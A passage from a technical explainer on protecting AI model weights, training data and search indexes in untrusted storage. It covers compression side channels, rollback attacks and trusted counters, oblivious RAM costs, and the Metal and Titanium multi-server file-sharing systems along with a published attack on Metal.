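The attack on attachments was the most practical. After three backups, it could identify which of 4,096 possible files the victim had received, even while the victim was using the phone normally. The other two attacks required a phone with no other activity. The compression attack needed up to 21 backups, or three weeks at WhatsApp's most frequent automatic setting, to identify one message among 1,000 candidates. The attack on the index needed up to 16 backups and 44 messages to determine which of only two possible messages the victim had received.

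Fábrega and colleagues didn't consider this an immediate danger to users. Signal, another messaging service, fixed a related flaw that revealed how many contacts and messages a user had. WhatsApp paid the researchers a reward but hadn't changed its backups when they published.

#### AI systems that mix outside and confidential data

The researchers warn that other software could have the same problem if it indexes trusted and untrusted data together. Many AI systems do this. A company's assistant may keep one search index for internal documents and incoming customer emails. A chatbot provider may compress conversations from many customers into the same log file, and a developer may combine user feedback with private examples in a fine-tuning dataset. In each case an outsider can add text, and someone who sees the encrypted file's length might learn about the other data in the file. Nobody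 appears to have tested such a system for this problem.

Small files that store data in the order it arrives are the most exposed. The compression method WhatsApp uses finds repeated text only within the previous 32 KB, so the attacker's text has to be close to the secret. An attacker might manage this in a chat log by sending a message at the right time. In a shuffled 4 GB training shard, the chance of a planted document falling within 32 KB of a particular secret is about one in 61,000, and changes elsewhere in the shard would usually hide the effect.

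Weights are safe from this kind of attack. Planted training data can change what a model learns but not the length of its file.

A developer can prevent most of these leaks by keeping outside data in separate files and indexes, and compressing each separately before encryption. The developer should also avoid deduplicating outside data against its own. An assistant must then search two indexes for each question, but it can still combine the results in protected memory.

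### Restoring an old copy

An operator who can't forge or decrypt anything can still return a disk to an earlier state. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) calls this a rollback attack and defines it as making software read data that reflects only its earlier operations. If a developer has saved versions 1 to 42 of a model, a malicious host could present the disk as it was after version 41.

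Encryption doesn't detect the change because version 41 decrypts with the same key. An integrity tag doesn't detect it either, because the host restores the old data together with the valid tag the developer saved for it.

The choice of protection determines how freely the host can combine old and new data. The table covers the case where the virtual machine keeps its integrity records on the disk and the host can restart the machine. A hash tree combines the codes for all the blocks into one short code for the whole disk.

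| Protection | What the host can do without detection |
|---|---|
| Encryption alone | Scramble blocks, or restore old ones in any combination |
| Encryption and a tag for each sector | Restore old sectors in any combination |
| Encryption and a hash tree for the whole disk | Restore the whole disk to an earlier date |
| The same, with a trusted counter | None of these, though it can still withhold data |

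An attacker could benefit from combining old and new blocks. Suppose a company fine-tunes the last four layers of the example model to make it refuse dangerous requests, and overwrites the old weights in place. A host with an earlier snapshot could restore the old contents of the 6.85 GB that changed. The virtual machine would then load the original model, and the host would have undone the safety training without reading any weights.

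Datasets are open to the same attack. A host could bring back records that the developer had removed because they were poisoned or because someone had withdrawn consent. *MammothDP* (2026) deals with a subtler case, in which a protected program trains a model on private data and tracks a privacy budget, a limit on how much its results may reveal about individuals. If the host could restore the disk to its state before the program used the budget, it could make the program use the same budget again.

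#### Why a restart matters

While a virtual machine is running, it can keep the latest integrity records in protected memory and reject old data. A restart erases that memory, so the host can crash the machine, restore an old copy of the disk and restart the machine. Chu and colleagues point out that the machine can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash. In their example, a program blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and stores the count on disk. The host can get unlimited guesses by repeatedly crashing the program and restoring the disk.

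The machine therefore needs to keep something outside the disk that survives a restart and that the host can't turn back. The usual choice is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains how it works. Each time the software saves its data, it increases the counter and includes the new number in the protected data. When it loads the data, it compares the two:

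accept the data only if the tag is valid and the stored number = the counter

If the host restores version 41, its tag is valid but the counter reads 42, so the software rejects it.

*MammothDP* uses a hash chain in place of a number. After each new input, the program computes:

new history = H(old history, input)

The system saves the result with the model and the remaining budget, and stores a second copy of the result in a separate component outside the disk. After a restart, it continues only if the two copies match.

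#### The drawbacks of counters

A crash at the wrong moment can leave the counter and the disk out of sync. The software may then report an attack even though the host is honest. A counter is also usually tied to one machine, so moving the software to another server requires help from a trusted party.

A confidential virtual machine needs an external counter, which can be slow. Sommer and colleagues cite delays of 60 to 250 milliseconds per update for the counters in SGX, an older Intel technology, and report that these counters can wear out within days. *CRISP* (2024) found similar problems with the counters in security chips called TPMs, and instead uses a counter built into certain flash memory, which is faster and lasts much longer.

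Speed matters less for checkpoints than for a busy database. A run that saved a checkpoint every ten minutes would need only 144 updates a day, which would take 36 seconds in total at 250 milliseconds each.

A finished model may not need a counter. The developer can put the hash of the approved version into the software that loads the model, so that it rejects every other version, and attestation can confirm that the software is genuine. But after the developer releases a new model, the host could still start the old software with the old weights, so whoever controls the key must stop giving it to the old software.

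#### Recovery and legitimate rollbacks

Detecting a rollback prevents the software from using old data, but doesn't bring back the new data. Chu and colleagues' system, Rollbaccine, also copies every write to other machines so that the software can recover it. The system waits for a copy to finish only when the software requests confirmation that the data is safely stored, and makes all other copies in the background. This slowed most of their tests by no more than 19 percent. A simulated mail server, which constantly requests confirmation, lost 71 percent of its speed.

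Developers also go back to old versions on purpose, for example to restart a training run that went wrong from an earlier checkpoint. A system that rejects every old copy would prevent this. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called REBOUND, which allows a rollback only if it satisfies the owner's policy and records each rollback in a log that reveals tampering. The paper tests REBOUND on software releases, where it added little delay, but not on models. If a developer used such a system to restore last week's checkpoint, an auditor could later confirm from the log that the developer had authorised it.

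## Hiding which blocks are read: oblivious RAM

Integrity checks and trusted counters don't stop a storage operator from watching which blocks a program reads. The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which Goldreich and Ostrovsky first studied as a way to protect software from piracy. It keeps moving and re-encrypting the stored blocks, so the operator can't tell from the locations a program reads which data it wants. This requires many extra reads and writes, which are wasted on a model that a server loads whole but can be worthwhile for a large search index.

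### The security definition

*Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) treats the storage as N blocks of equal size. Each request reads or writes one block. For a sequence of requests y, let A(y) be the list of storage locations the client accesses to carry them out. The scheme is secure if, for any two sequences y and z of the same length, nobody but the client can feasibly tell A(y) from A(z). It must also return the right data, except with a negligible chance of failure.

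Under this definition, the operator must not be able to tell even very different sequences apart, such as a million reads of one block and writes to a million different blocks. The operator therefore can't learn which block a program requests, when the program last used it, whether two requests were for the same block, or whether a request was a read or a write.

But the definition gives no guarantee for sequences of different lengths. It also leaves out timing, so the operator may still learn when and how often the program makes requests.

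### Why one shuffle is not enough

Encrypting names and addresses doesn't hide repeated reads. If a server fetches one customer's adapter from location 7 every weekday at nine, the operator can still follow that customer's habits.

Secretly shuffling the adapters once hides which block the program reads only until it reads the same block again. If the customer's adapter moved to location 12, for example, the server would then read location 12 every morning.

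A block therefore has to move each time the program uses it. If the server moved only that block, the operator could see it go from location 7 to location 12 and keep following it, so the server has to move it together with others that look the same.

### How Path ORAM works

Path ORAM, by Stefanov and colleagues, is the basis for many later designs. It arranges the storage as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a fixed number of blocks, usually four, and dummy blocks fill any empty places. After encryption, the dummies look the same as real blocks.

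The trusted machine keeps a position map and a stash hidden from the operator. The position map records the leaf of the tree assigned to each block, and the stash holds the few blocks that don't currently fit in the tree. A block is always either in the stash or on the path from the root to its assigned leaf.

To read or write a block, the program does the following:

1. Look up the block's leaf in the position map, then assign the block a new leaf at random.
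2. Read and decrypt every bucket on the path to the old leaf, and put the real blocks in the stash.
3. Use the block, or change its contents.
4. Refill the same path from the leaf upwards, placing each block as deep as its own assigned leaf allows. Fill the gaps with dummies, encrypt everything afresh and write the path back.

#### One access in a tree of eight leaves

A tree with eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, has 15 buckets in four levels. Suppose the program wants block B, which the position map assigns to leaf 5. The program draws a new leaf for B, which happens to be 2, and then reads the path to leaf 5. At four blocks per bucket, that is 16 blocks. Suppose four of them are real:

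| Block | Assigned leaf | Where the program finds it | Where the program puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5, changed to 2 | Bucket above leaves 4 and 5 | Root |
| C | 3 | Root | Root |
| E | 5 | Root | Leaf 5 |
| F | 7 | Bucket above leaves 4 to 7 | Bucket above leaves 4 to 7 |

The paths to leaves 2 and 5 share only the root, so B has to go there. E can move down to leaf 5. The program adds 12 dummies and writes 16 blocks back. If each bucket had room for only one block, B and C couldn't both fit in the root, and one of them would stay in the stash.

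The operator sees the program read and rewrite the path to leaf 5. The next time the program requests B, it will read the path to leaf 2. The operator never saw the program choose that leaf, and every leaf was equally likely, so a second request for B looks like a first request for any other block. With eight leaves, every possible sequence of M paths has probability (1/8)ᴹ, regardless of which blocks the program requests.

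#### The stash and the position map

The scheme fails if the stash overflows. For buckets of five blocks, Stefanov and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that more than R blocks are in the stash after any sequence of requests:

probability ≤ 14 × 0.6002ᴿ

A stash of 114 blocks brings this below 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. The paper's simulations suggest that 63 blocks would be enough, or 89 with buckets of four. The proof doesn't cover buckets of four, so the 89 figure depends on extrapolating from about 250 billion simulated requests.

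The position map is small when the blocks are large. For the example model, it takes about 300 KB with 1 MiB blocks but would take about 112 MB with 4 KiB blocks. A machine without enough memory can store the map in a second, smaller oblivious RAM, but then every request needs extra accesses to find the block.

Path ORAM can also detect an operator who alters blocks. The program gives each bucket a hash that covers its blocks and the hashes of the two buckets below it, so the root's hash covers the whole tree. The trusted machine can use the root's hash to reject old or altered data. After a restart, the machine needs a trusted counter or something similar to confirm it has the latest root hash.

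### Loading a model through oblivious RAM

The example model fills 134,571 blocks of 1 MiB. That is slightly more than 2¹⁷, so the tree needs 2¹⁸ leaves, and each path has 19 buckets. With four blocks per bucket, the program reads 76 blocks and writes 76 for each block it accesses.

Loading the whole model this way would move 134,571 × 152 blocks, or about 21.4 TB, to read 141 GB of weights. At 1 GB/s, it would take six hours instead of less than two and a half minutes. Half of the traffic would be writes, so each load would write 10.7 TB, which wears a solid-state drive. The tree would take 2.2 TB, nearly 16 times the size of the model. Stefanov and colleagues used a tree one level shorter in their experiments, which would reduce the traffic to 20.3 TB and halve the storage.

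Training checkpoints would be even more expensive. Saving one full 988 GB checkpoint of the example model would move about 166 TB.

Reading the thirty shards in order, as most servers already do, hides the choice of block just as well as oblivious RAM does, with much less overhead. The operator can see that the server loaded about 141 GB, but would also learn this from the number of accesses to an oblivious RAM.

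Oblivious RAM moves less data than reading the whole file only when the program needs a small part of it. For the example model, Path ORAM moves 152 blocks for each block the program needs, while reading the whole file moves 134,571. The two methods move the same amount when the program needs about 885 blocks, or 0.7 percent of the model. If the machine can keep the whole file in protected memory, it has to read the file only once, and later requests cause no storage traffic.

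Oblivious RAM is therefore best suited to tables too large for memory, where each request needs only a few small entries and the choice of entries would reveal a secret.

### The logarithmic lower bound

A better design could reduce these costs, but there is a limit. Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, consider n blocks of r bits each and a trusted machine with m bits of memory. They prove that the amount of data moved for each bit wanted must grow at least in proportion to:

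log(n × r ÷ m)

When the trusted memory is much smaller than the data, this lower bound is roughly log n. Path ORAM's traffic also grows with log n if the blocks are large enough, so a better design can improve only the constant factor. The theorem doesn't specify that factor, so a developer can't use it to work out whether 152 blocks could be reduced to 50.

The logarithm comes from an argument about a program that writes many blocks and then reads them back. The program's memory is too small to hold them all, so during the reads it must return to many locations it touched during the writes. The operator can count those returns. A secure scheme must make about as many returns for every other sequence of reads and writes of the same length, or the count would reveal what the program was doing. Larsen and Nielsen apply this argument to the two halves of a sequence, then to the halves of each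 half, and so on. Each round of halving accounts for separate traffic, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

The formula also shows why loading a model into memory avoids the problem. If m is as large as n × r, the logarithm is zero.

The bound applies when the program must answer each request before it knows the next one and the server only stores and returns data. Schemes in which the server also computes on encrypted blocks can move less data, but the computation adds overhead.

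Finished weights might also be an exception, because a developer writes them once and a server then only reads them. Larsen and Nielsen's argument needs both reads and writes. In *Is there an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound for Online Reads?*, Weiss and Wichs (2018) left open whether the bound holds for reads alone. They linked more efficient schemes to mathematical tools, including a type of error-correcting code. Nobody had built these tools with the necessary properties, but existing methods couldn't rule them out.

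### Embedding tables

Recommendation systems are good candidates for oblivious RAM. Their reads can show which products people look at. *FEDORA* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that these systems' embedding tables can have billions of rows of only 64 to 256 bytes each.

*LAORAM* (2021) describes a faster oblivious RAM for training such tables. The next training examples are often known in advance, so LAORAM can place rows that will soon be needed together on the same path and fetch several in one access. It was about five times faster than Path ORAM, but tables of 1 to 2 GB grew to 8 to 16 GB. The design protects reads of a computer's main memory, not of a disk.

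FEDORA, a system for federated learning, puts the tables on a solid-state drive. In federated learning, people's phones train a shared model without sending their raw data to the company. Each phone downloads only the rows for its owner's data, and oblivious RAM hides which rows those are. Compared with a simpler oblivious design on the same kind of drive, FEDORA reduced the delay by a factor of five on average and made the drive last 158 times longer. Drive life matters here because writes wear out solid-state drives, and oblivious RAM adds a write to every read.

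#### Hiding the number of rows

Liu and colleagues also had to hide the number of accesses. If 100 phones each request one row, an ordinary oblivious RAM makes 100 accesses. Fetching each distinct row only once would save time, but if every phone requested the same row, the server would make only one access, and the operator would learn that all 100 users had something in common.

FEDORA instead makes a random number of accesses that is usually close to the number of distinct rows. In the simplest version, if the phones need u distinct rows, the chance of making i accesses is proportional to:

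e^(−ε × |u − i| ÷ 2)

The setting ε controls privacy. Changing a single value in a user's data, such as one recent purchase, can change the probability of any given number of accesses by at most a factor of e^ε. If n values change, the limit rises to e^(n × ε), so a user's data as a whole has weaker protection. A lower ε gives more privacy, but the server will more often make unnecessary accesses or leave out rows the model needs.

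The largest factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 10, the guarantee alone would therefore still let an operator learn a lot about even one value, though Liu and colleagues note that many researchers consider ε up to 10 reasonably safe.

#### Vocabulary tables in language models

Language models have smaller tables, and developers can protect them with less overhead. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much oblivious RAM slows lookups in protected memory. Lookups took 40 times as long on average in recommendation models, and 200 times as long for a language-model prompt of 256 word fragments.

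The researchers got better results by replacing the table with a small neural network that calculates each row from the fragment's number, accessing the same memory locations in the same order every time. A GPT-2 model adapted this way ran only 2 to 5 percent slower than an unprotected version. It processed prompts up to 1.32 times faster than the same model with oblivious RAM. The difference is much smaller than 200-fold because lookups are a tiny part of a language model's work.

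The main drawback is that the developer has to fine-tune the model to use the calculated rows. It would be easier for the owner of the example model to keep the whole table in memory, but this wouldn't hide lookups from a spy who can watch memory.

### Encrypted search for AI assistants

Oblivious RAM now looks affordable for the search indexes that AI assistants use. Compass (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lets a user search embeddings on an untrusted server, with accuracy similar to unencrypted search. The user's device runs the trusted side of the oblivious RAM, so every step of a search must cross the network. Rathee and colleagues report that Compass takes more than a second to search 10 million embeddings and handles about 100 searches per dollar.

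Rathee and colleagues' own system, Onyx, runs the trusted side in a confidential virtual machine next to the disk. Moving Compass there would help, but on 20 million embeddings it still took about 160 milliseconds per search, compared with 12 for Onyx. Compass also needed at least four processor cores and eight units of disk capacity, while Onyx needed one of each. They estimate that Onyx can handle more than 8 million searches per dollar.

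A disk can handle a limited number of operations and bytes per second, and earlier designs reduced one by increasing the other. The table applies Rathee and colleagues' formulas to 20 million blocks. Ring ORAM is a version of Path ORAM that usually reads one block from each bucket instead of the whole bucket.

| Scheme | Disk operations per block wanted | Data moved per block wanted |
|---|---|---|
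| Ring ORAM | 61 | 73 blocks |
| Path ORAM, with three levels of the tree stored together | 16 | 449 blocks |
| Onyx | 8 | 97 blocks |

Onyx gives each bucket eight branches instead of two, which makes the tree a third as deep. It also keeps a record of each bucket's contents in protected memory, so it doesn't have to read that record from disk first.

Onyx also searches differently, using short approximations to reject most candidates and fetching the full embeddings, up to 3 KB each, only for the rest. It always examines the same number of candidates so that the operator can't learn anything about the question by counting reads.

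Onyx makes the index larger, but not prohibitively so. A 64 GB index grew to 171 GB, compared with 1,361 GB for Compass in a confidential virtual machine.

Onyx protects only reads from the disk. A spy on the same processor might still learn about a search from how the virtual machine uses its memory. A doubly oblivious design also hides those memory accesses, including lookups in the position map and stash. *O2N2* (2026) develops a search system of this kind. In the doubly oblivious schemes it describes, the time per access grows roughly with the square of log N, so the extra protection slows searches more as the index grows.

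### Experts and adapters

Nobody appears to have built an oblivious RAM for a mixture-of-experts model that reads its experts from disk. The closest work is *TENNOR* (2026), which applies oblivious computation to neural networks in trusted hardware. It defines a computation as oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public facts, such as the length of the input.

Oblivious RAM is probably the wrong tool for most such models. If each of the 32 experts in a layer of gpt-oss-20b were one block in a Path ORAM, the software would move 48 experts' worth of data to fetch one expert, or 192 to fetch the four it uses at a time. Reading all 32 experts would also hide which four it used, with one-sixth of the traffic and no writes.

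Reading everything would also move less data than Path ORAM in a layer with 256 experts, eight of them active. Path ORAM would move 576 experts' worth of data, more than twice the size of the layer. With eight active experts, Path ORAM moves less data only when a layer has more than about 700 experts, though a more efficient design would lower that threshold. Either method would be very slow if the software repeated it for every word fragment, so the practical solution is to keep all the experts in memory.

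Customer adapters are a better fit for oblivious RAM because each request uses only one file out of many. Suppose a company stores 10,000 adapters of 65.5 MB each and treats each adapter as one block. Each access would move 7.9 GB, compared with 655 GB to read them all. At 10 GB/s, this would add about 0.8 seconds each time the server fetched an adapter.

However, the adapters would take up 8.6 TB instead of 655 GB, and a stash with room for 89 of them would need 5.8 GB of protected memory. The company would also have to pad every adapter to the same length. If it had a machine with 655 GB of spare protected memory, it could load all the adapters once and avoid oblivious RAM.

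### What the operator can still see

Even a perfect oblivious RAM reveals how many requests a program makes. In the adapter example, the operator could no longer follow one customer but could still see the whole service getting busier. If the software used oblivious RAM for individual experts, the number of accesses would reveal the length of each reply.

The operator can also see when requests arrive. A server could hide both the number and the timing of requests by making one access every second, using a random path when it had no real request. For the adapters, this would move about 680 TB a day, half of it writes. The server would need more frequent accesses if customers sometimes requested several adapters in one second.

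The operator can also see the total size of the storage. A Path ORAM with 2¹⁸ leaves and 1 MiB blocks would normally hold between 137 and 275 GB, the same range the operator would infer if the owner padded the example model to a power of two. But if the server loaded the whole model through the oblivious RAM, the operator could count 134,571 accesses and calculate the model's size to within 1 MiB.

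### Cheaper schemes with weaker guarantees

A company that mainly wants to hide which items are popular can use frequency smoothing, described in *Pancake* (Grubbs, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020). The method stores extra copies of popular items and adds fake requests so that the server receives requests for every copy equally often.

For example, suppose a company gets four requests for customer A's adapter, two for B's, and one each for C's and D's. It could store two copies of A's adapter and split A's requests between them. If it also made one fake request for C's adapter and one for D's, each of the five stored adapters would receive two requests. The company would also need some dummy adapters, because otherwise the number of copies would suggest how uneven the demand was.

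Pancake ran at a third to a sixth of the speed of unprotected databases. In tests on standard workloads, it handled 229 times as many requests as Path ORAM. According to *Shortstack* (2022), Pancake's extra traffic is a small constant factor, while oblivious RAM's grows with the logarithm of the number of items. But Pancake protects only against a persistent observer who changes nothing, whereas oblivious RAM can also protect against an active operator.

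Frequency smoothing requires a good estimate of how often people request each item. If customer D suddenly became much busier, the server would use D's adapter more than the others until the company adjusted the copies and fake requests. Even if the totals were equal, the operator might notice that the server tended to read certain locations one after another if B always sent a request just after A.

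*Cloak* (2026) uses a fixed pattern of reads that resembles ordinary demand, which requires fewer fake requests than spreading reads evenly. Because the pattern doesn't depend on what users request, it is designed to reveal nothing about the real access pattern. On records of real use, Cloak's overhead was as low as 1.1 times that of simple unencrypted storage.

Cloak depends on a trusted proxy, a separate machine that receives all the real requests and decides what to read. Its lowest overhead figure comes from general storage workloads, not models or adapters. A service with unpredictable demand would probably need more fake requests or longer waits.

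## Hiding who opens which file: Metal and Titanium

Path ORAM and Cloak both depend on a trusted machine that records where all the data is stored. This works for a company that reads its own files. It is harder for a developer who shares files with contractors, customers or outside evaluators, because any of them might be helping the storage operator. The developer may also want to hide who is reading. If an evaluator who specialises in biological weapons starts opening files, a rival could guess what the developer is worried about without reading the files.

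### Why sharing breaks oblivious RAM

In an ordinary oblivious RAM, anyone who reads a block needs the encryption key, the position map and the stash. If ten contractors share one store and one of them passes these to the operator, the operator learns where every file is and can see which files the other nine open, as if there were no oblivious RAM.

If each owner had a separate oblivious RAM, the operator would see whose store a program reads. *Maliciously Secure Multi-Client ORAM* (Maffei, Malavolta and colleagues, 2017) points out that to hide this, the program would have to make a fake access to each of the other owners' stores. With 50 owners, every read would take 50 accesses.

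They also prove a lower bound for schemes in which users deal directly with a single server. For such a scheme to be secure against an operator who colludes with users, the server must touch, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the store's locations each time someone opens a file.

To see why, suppose a store holds 1,000 test files and a contractor has permission to read all of them. To open file 17 without searching everywhere, the contractor's software must know which locations might hold it, and the contractor can share those locations with the operator. If another user's request then touches 50 locations, none of which could hold file 17, the operator can rule that file out. Repeating this check for the other 999 files leaves a short list of files the user might have opened. The operator learns nothing only if the request touches at least one possible location for every file, which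 means touching most of the store.

The theorem sets a minimum on the server's work, not on the amount of data it sends. Private information retrieval lets a client fetch an entry without the server learning which one. The reply can be small, but the server still has to process the whole database. In a single-server system that Maffei and colleagues built this way, each access to a 256 MB database took about 14 seconds on average.

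The problem would be much worse in larger stores. Chen, Hoang and colleagues calculate in *Titanium* (2022) that in a store slightly larger than the example model, with ten million 16 KB files, a single write would require rewriting at least 150 GB. This would take twelve minutes on a solid-state drive, and a thousand such writes would wear out a drive rated for 150 TB of writes.

There are two ways around the theorem. Users can send their requests through a proxy they all trust, or the store can use several servers, at least one of which is honest.

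### How Metal works

Chen and Popa took the second approach in *Metal* (2020), a file-sharing system with two servers. It protects users as long as the servers don't combine their information.

A user's software splits each request into two shares, each random on its own, and sends one to each server. To request file 5, which is 101 in binary, the software might pick the random share 011 and compute the other as 101 ⊕ 011 = 110.

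The servers then run the trusted side of an oblivious RAM inside Yao's garbled circuits, a method that lets two parties compute a result from their secret inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. Neither server can see the position map, and users never access it, so a dishonest user has nothing useful to pass on.

Chen and Popa estimate that if the joint computation handled whole files, opening one 64 KB file in a store of about a million would take at least 75 seconds and send more than 1 GB between the servers. Metal therefore uses two trees of the same shape. A small index tree inside the joint computation records where each file is. A large data tree, on the first server's disk, holds the encrypted files in the matching places. Decrypting a file takes two keys, and each server has one.

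Opening a file works like this:

1. The user's software sends each server a share of the request and a share of an access token.
2. The joint computation checks the token and finds the file in the index tree. It tells the servers which path to read but not which block on that path holds the file.
3. The first server encrypts every block on the path and in the stash with a different temporary key, shuffles them and sends them to the second server. The joint computation gives the second server the temporary key for the right block only.
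4. Each server does its half of the decryption, and the user's software combines the results.
5. The joint computation works out how to rearrange the blocks and splits the rearrangement into two shuffles. Each server applies one of them and re-encrypts the blocks, so neither knows where any block ends up.

Writing follows the same steps, except that the user gets a dummy block back and the new contents go into the stash.

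#### Anonymous access tokens

A token is an encrypted note, such as "File 17: read and write", that only the joint computation can decrypt. The user's software splits it differently each time, so the servers can't detect when someone reuses a token.

To receive files from a colleague, a user first gives the colleague an "anonym", a kind of address that nobody can link to the user's other addresses. When the colleague shares a file, the first server adds an encrypted token to a public list. Everyone downloads the whole list but can decrypt only their own tokens, so the servers can't count the files each person receives. A list of 10,000 tokens is only 1 MB.

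The user keeps the token, so the owner can withdraw permission only by discarding the file, creating a new one and sharing it with everyone who should still have access.

#### What Metal hides

Metal hides the contents of a file, who opened it, whether they read or changed it, and who shared it with whom. Users also have to hide their network addresses with a tool such as Tor, or the servers could identify them by their connections. Anyone with permission to read a file can still tell that it has changed.

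The servers can see when each request arrives and whether it creates an account, shares a file or opens one. Users could hide this by sending dummy requests of every type on a schedule, but Chen and Popa think that would add a lot of overhead. Metal can't prevent a server from denying service, and it assumes that both servers follow the protocol, though one may secretly analyze everything it sees.

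Every file in a Metal store has the same length, so owners have to split larger files into pieces. As with Path ORAM, the servers could probably recognise a large file by counting requests.

#### Speed

Chen and Popa tested Metal with 1,048,576 files of 64 KB, using one server in California and one in Oregon. Opening a file took 3.62 seconds, or 8.0 seconds through Tor, and required sending about 105 MB between the servers, roughly 1,600 times the size of the file. They estimate that Maffei and colleagues' single-server system would take 2,055 seconds on average for the same store, and more than eight days in the worst case.

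Metal's delay grows slowly with the number of files but quickly with their size. With the same number of 1 MB files, each access took 28.8 seconds.

Metal handles requests one at a time. At 3.62 seconds each, all the users together can make about 24,000 requests a day. Chen and Popa suggest adding more pairs of servers to share the reads, but each write would then have to go to every pair, and this would usually reveal which requests were writes.

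### How a dishonest server can decrypt Metal's files

Chen, Hoang and colleagues showed that a server willing to break the rules can read any file in Metal with help from one user, who could simply be an account the operator created. The attack substitutes one encrypted block for another:

1. The first server picks an encrypted block it wants to read.
2. The colluding user asks to open any file they have permission to read.
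3. In place of the blocks on the path, the first server sends copies of the block it picked.
4. The second server selects one of the copies, as the protocol requires, and helps to decrypt it.
5. The user receives the contents and passes them to the first server.

The honest server can't detect the swap because Metal constantly re-encrypts blocks, so they all look like random data. The second server can carry out a similar attack by submitting a different block from the one it was supposed to select. Either server can also substitute a block to give an honest user a forged file.

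Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Metal's designers never promised protection against a server that deviates from the protocol. But an operator who can't be caught has little reason to follow it. The main limit on the attack is Metal's speed. In a store of 1 MB pieces, stealing a decryption key would take one request, and stealing the whole example model would take as many requests as loading it.

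A dishonest server can also learn smaller secrets by damaging data on purpose. If the first server replaces the blocks near the top of the tree with dummies and the user seems to receive the wrong file, the server learns that someone had recently opened the file the user requested.

### How Titanium prevents the attack

Titanium splits the files themselves among N servers, so no server has a complete encrypted copy. For each piece of data x, the servers also hold shares of a tag:

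tag = α × x

The number α is secret, and each server has only a share of it. If a server changes its share of the data, the tag no longer matches. Suppose that x is 7, split into 5 and 2, and α is 3, so the tag is α × x = 21. A server that changes its 5 to a 6 turns the data into 8, which needs a tag of 24. To avoid detection, it would have to add α, here 3, to its share of the tag, but it has only a share of α. In the real system, α has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

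The tags also prevent a rollback, because old shares from a dishonest server don't fit the honest server's current ones. A single honest server can detect the change and refuse to release the data, so Titanium protects users even if all the other servers work together.

A server could still alter data on its way to the user. To prevent this, the user's software picks a random number β after receiving the data s₁ to sₙ and a random mask r, and computes:

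f(β) = r + s₁β + s₂β² + … + sₙβⁿ

The joint computation does the same with the original data. If a server has altered anything, the two results almost certainly differ.

Titanium also makes it easier to withdraw permission. The servers keep a hidden table of who can open which file, and the owner can change an entry at any time. For about 16.8 million files and 4,096 users, the table adds about 1 KB per file.

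Protection against dishonest servers makes Titanium three to four times slower than Metal. The table shows results from both teams' tests with two servers. The teams used different machines and software, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Number of files | File size | Time per access | Data sent between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 1.05 million | 4 KB | 1.61 seconds | 55 MB |
| Metal | 1.05 million | 64 KB | 3.62 seconds | 105 MB |
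| Titanium | 1.05 million | 4 KB | 5.4 seconds | 251 MB |
| Titanium | 16.8 million | 16 KB | 8.4 seconds | 872 MB |

Adding servers makes Titanium slower. Accessing one of 1.05 million 4 KB files took 6.7 seconds with three servers and 8.2 seconds with four. Doing part of the work in advance, while the servers are idle, reduced the wait by 30 to 40 percent. Like Metal, Titanium handles requests one at a time.

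### Loading the example model

Neither team tested a large model, so these figures are extrapolations. Loading the example model in 64 KB pieces would take 2,153,129 accesses. At 3.62 seconds per access, Metal would need about 90 days. It would also send 226 TB between the servers. The real time would probably be longer, because the model is about twice the size of the store used to measure the 3.62 seconds.

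With larger pieces of 1 MB, the time to load the model would fall to about 45 days, and this time the test store was large enough to hold the model. Uploading the model through Metal would take another 45 days, since writing is as slow as reading. Path ORAM would load the model in about six hours at 1 GB/s.

Titanium's largest test store, about 275 GB, could also hold the model. Loading the model in 16 KB pieces would take 8,612,513 accesses and about 2.3 years. A faster network might help, but not enough to make either system practical for weights.

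### Later systems

Newer work improves parts of this design, but nobody appears to have published a faster system with the same protections.

*MVP-ORAM* (Vassantlal, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes an oblivious RAM that many people can use at once. It works correctly as long as fewer than a third of its servers are malicious. With ten servers and 50 users, it handled more than 350 accesses per second to 4 KB blocks. At that rate, the users would take about 27 hours to read the whole example model if they divided up the work.

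However, the users of each store have to trust one another. The standard version also has a weaker guarantee, which assumes that people mostly request a few popular blocks and that the attacker can't make requests. If two people request the same rarely used block at the same moment, the servers may be able to detect this. Loading a model fits the first assumption poorly because it reads every block equally often. The researchers also describe a stronger but slower version that uses dummy requests.

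Other recent systems hide only which file someone downloads. *PIR-DSN* (2025) adds private information retrieval to decentralised storage networks, where many independent operators store files. One version works with a single operator, and another uses several operators that hold copies of the same files. The system might suit a company that wants to download a public dataset without revealing which one, but it doesn't replace private file sharing.

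### Are two servers really independent?

Both teams ran their test servers on Amazon. Chen and Popa put Metal's two servers in different regions to simulate separate control. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but a developer who used the same arrangement in production would have no protection against Amazon, which could combine the information from both servers. Titanium tolerates four corrupt servers out of five, but if one company runs all five, they may all be corrupt.

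Separate accounts or regions might still help against an intruder or employee with access to only one of them. To protect against the provider, the developer needs at least two companies whose staff and administrators don't overlap. The network delay between the companies need not be a problem, because Chen and Popa's test already had a 19-millisecond round trip between servers. But every access would send 105 MB from one company's network to the other's, and cloud providers often charge for data that leaves their network.

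If all the users trust the developer, using one of the developer's machines as a proxy for an ordinary oblivious RAM would be simpler than using Metal. Metal makes more sense when users also want privacy from the developer. For instance, an outside evaluator might not want the developer to know which test files it is using. The developer and a cloud provider could then run one server each, provided that the evaluator trusts them not to collude.

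A confidential virtual machine could also act as the proxy, as one does in Onyx, even on a single provider's hardware. Chen and colleagues note that systems based on secure hardware tend to be very efficient but require users to trust the hardware to resist attacks. For most developers who already run their models on such hardware, trusting it is probably better than waiting several seconds for each file.

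### Files small enough to share this way

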